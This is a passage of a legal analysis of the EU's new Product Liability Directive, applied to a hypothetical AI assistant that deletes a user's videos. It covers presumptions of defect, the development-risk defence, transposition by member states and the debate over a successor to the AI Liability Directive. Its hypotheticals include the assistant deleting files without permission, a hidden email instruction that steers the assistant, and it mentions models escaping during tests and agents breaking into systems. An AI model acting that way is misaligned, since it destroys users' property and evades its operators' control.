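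A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. This presumption would make the case easier to prove if the designer had told the assistant to leave the Videos folder alone and the assistant had deleted it anyway. It helps much less when the assistant filled a gap in its instructions in a plausible way, because the parties then disagree about whether it malfunctioned at all.

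The presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulties of proof may be more useful. The directive mentions machine learning as a possible source of such difficulties, and the sister would only have to show that a defect is likely, not explain how the model works. This should help if nobody can tell whether the model or the file-listing tool picked the folder. It helps less with the main dispute, because even a full account of what the assistant did would not settle what the public is entitled to expect.

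If the sister does establish the defect, causation should be easy to prove. The court presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect, and lost files are typical of an assistant that deletes files without asking.

Her position will also depend on where she sues. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not clearly allow this. According to Inside Privacy, Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a party to create new documents, while Finland's limits such orders to how a party presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing.

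Wagner points out a contradiction in the directive. Under one article, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under another, a breach of mandatory safety rules only creates a presumption of defectiveness, which the company can rebut. He expects the European Court of Justice will have to settle this, and the answer could matter if lawmakers ever require agents to confirm deletions.

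### How long the company must keep looking for defects

The new directive keeps the development-risk defence, but the company has to look for defects over a longer period. Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on the knowledge that existed when the product went into circulation. The new directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers keeps control until it shuts the service down.

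Suppose the assistant has a fault that nobody could have discovered in December 2026. A researcher describes the fault in a paper in March 2027, and in June the fault causes the assistant to destroy the sister's videos. Under the old rule, the company could rely on the state of knowledge in December. Under the new rule, the company should lose, because the fault became discoverable while the company could still fix it.

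The company might try to avoid this result by arguing that it can choose which date counts. The defence is available if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was released "or" during the period of control, so the company could say it only has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect in December. But manufacturers would then always choose the earlier date, and the longer period would do nothing for victims. One recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, though another repeats both options. The purpose of the change favours the sister, but the wording is careless enough to lead to litigation.

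The directive does not give the company time to fix the defect either. If the paper appeared on a Monday and the assistant deleted the videos on Tuesday, the company could no longer claim that the defect was undiscoverable, even though it could hardly have released a fix by then. That is harsh, but it follows from strict liability, which doesn't depend on how quickly a careful company would have reacted.

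The company also can't argue that the defect arose after release if an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, caused it while the software was under the company's control. If an update in May made the assistant more willing to delete files, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that the December version was cautious.

The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, but it makes them liable if a missing update leaves a product unsafe. An exception applies if the owner fails to install an update the company supplied. That exception should not protect the company if the assistant was already defective when released, because the designer's failure to install the update would then be only an additional cause of the sister's loss.

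An update can legally create a new product if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. A chatbot released in the summer of 2026 would fall under the old directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. If the company gave the chatbot the power to delete files, and did so in February 2027, the new directive would probably apply from then on. The ten-year limit on claims would also start again.

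### Other people's acts and the agent's own choice

In English negligence law, a third party's later act can release a careless company from liability. Under the directive, such an act does not reduce the company's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. The directive gives the example of somebody who exploits a security weakness. If a thief used a hidden instruction in an email to make the assistant delete the videos, the company would still have to pay in full, provided that the assistant was less resistant to such tricks than the public was entitled to expect.

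The same rule covers the designer's vague instruction, because the designer is a third party to the sister's claim. If the designer sued over private files, the designer would be the victim, and a court could reduce or refuse damages because of the careless wording.

The rule on third parties probably does not cover the agent's own choice. The directive does not define a third party, but the recital on this rule refers to a "person" other than a business that might be liable, and software is not a person. The sister has to prove that the defect caused her loss, and the directive leaves much of the law on causation to national courts. The company therefore seems able to argue there that the agent's decision was the real cause.

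That argument should fail, because the agent is the product. If the defect is that it deletes files without asking, its decision to delete the videos is an example of the defect and not a separate event. It would also make no sense for the company to remain liable after a thief's deliberate crime but not after its own product's ordinary behaviour.

The answer is different if another company's agent is involved. An online storage service's agent might wrongly tell the laptop assistant that the videos have a backup. The company running that agent is a legal person, though the agent isn't one either, and the company's decision to run it is a third party's act. The laptop company would remain fully liable if its own assistant was defective because it relied too readily on the message. To decide whether the assistant was defective, the court would consider how other products could foreseeably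 affect it. If both agents were defective, the sister could claim the whole sum from either company.

All these protections depend on a defect. If the assistant found an online copy, tested it sensibly and still lost the videos, the company would not need to blame anyone else to avoid liability.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve had prepared drafts, and seven had taken only the first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

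Germany has since passed a new product liability law. The Bundestag notice *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the law had passed that week. Austria is further behind. Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament.

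If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but generally can't apply the directive itself against a private company. An Austrian whose files an agent deletes in January may therefore have a weaker claim than a German with the same loss.

Under Article 18, countries can also remove the development-risk defence. A country that already excludes the defence can continue to do so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December. A new exclusion must be limited to particular kinds of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. The country may also have to wait six months for the Commission's opinion.

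Finland's draft still excludes the defence for all products, so the laptop company could not use it there. Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive and could continue to do so. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany does so for genetically modified organisms. Inside Privacy lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the countries keeping the defence, sometimes with exceptions. Neither law firm mentions an exception for AI.

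Wagner advised Germany to keep the defence. He knows of no case in 40 years in which a German manufacturer used it successfully, so it leaves no significant gap in victims' protection. He also thinks it is hard to justify removing the defence for only one kind of product, though he notes that German law already denies it for genetically modified organisms, whose risks are especially hard to predict. Lawmakers could argue that the risks of AI agents are also especially hard to predict. But if the defence never succeeds, removing it would mainly save claimants the cost of arguing about it.

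### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over a successor

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the new directive. It would have kept national fault-based rules but, as Wagner describes it, given claimants access to evidence, along with linked presumptions about causation. It might have helped people such as the designer, whose professional losses fall outside product liability, though they would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

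The Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. In December, the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion on the proposed AI Liability Directive for the European Parliament's internal market committee, called the proposal "premature and unnecessary", as quoted in BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. He wanted to see first how the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the new product liability rules would work. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to drop the proposal. He accepts that product liability will still not cover some harm from AI, such as damage to reputation,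 but considers national tort law better at balancing such harm against freedom of information.

ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that Axel Voss, the centre-right German MEP who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called its withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He warned that 27 different legal systems would burden small European companies and benefit big technology firms. But he had earlier said he would consider dropping the proposal if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

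A July 2025 study for the European Parliament found both directives inadequate for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and recommended a separate strict liability regime for them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI*. A laptop assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so that regime would not help the designer.

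The argument returned after AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about new liability rules in a debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted the withdrawn directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

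In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who also supports new rules, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. For losses that the directive covers, the new product liability rules partly solve the second problem by letting a victim claim the full amount from any liable company.

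The 2024 directive already makes software companies liable in much the same way as charger manufacturers, so Van Sparrentak's comparison with a charger is a weaker argument for a new law than it sounds. She does identify a gap when she raises testing. A manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, so a model that escapes during a test may fall outside the directive. Kokalari's reply does not address that gap, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no right to compensation.

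Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such rules might help the next company whose systems an escaped model enters, but they would not help a designer who has lost €10,500 because an assistant went too far when tidying up a laptop.
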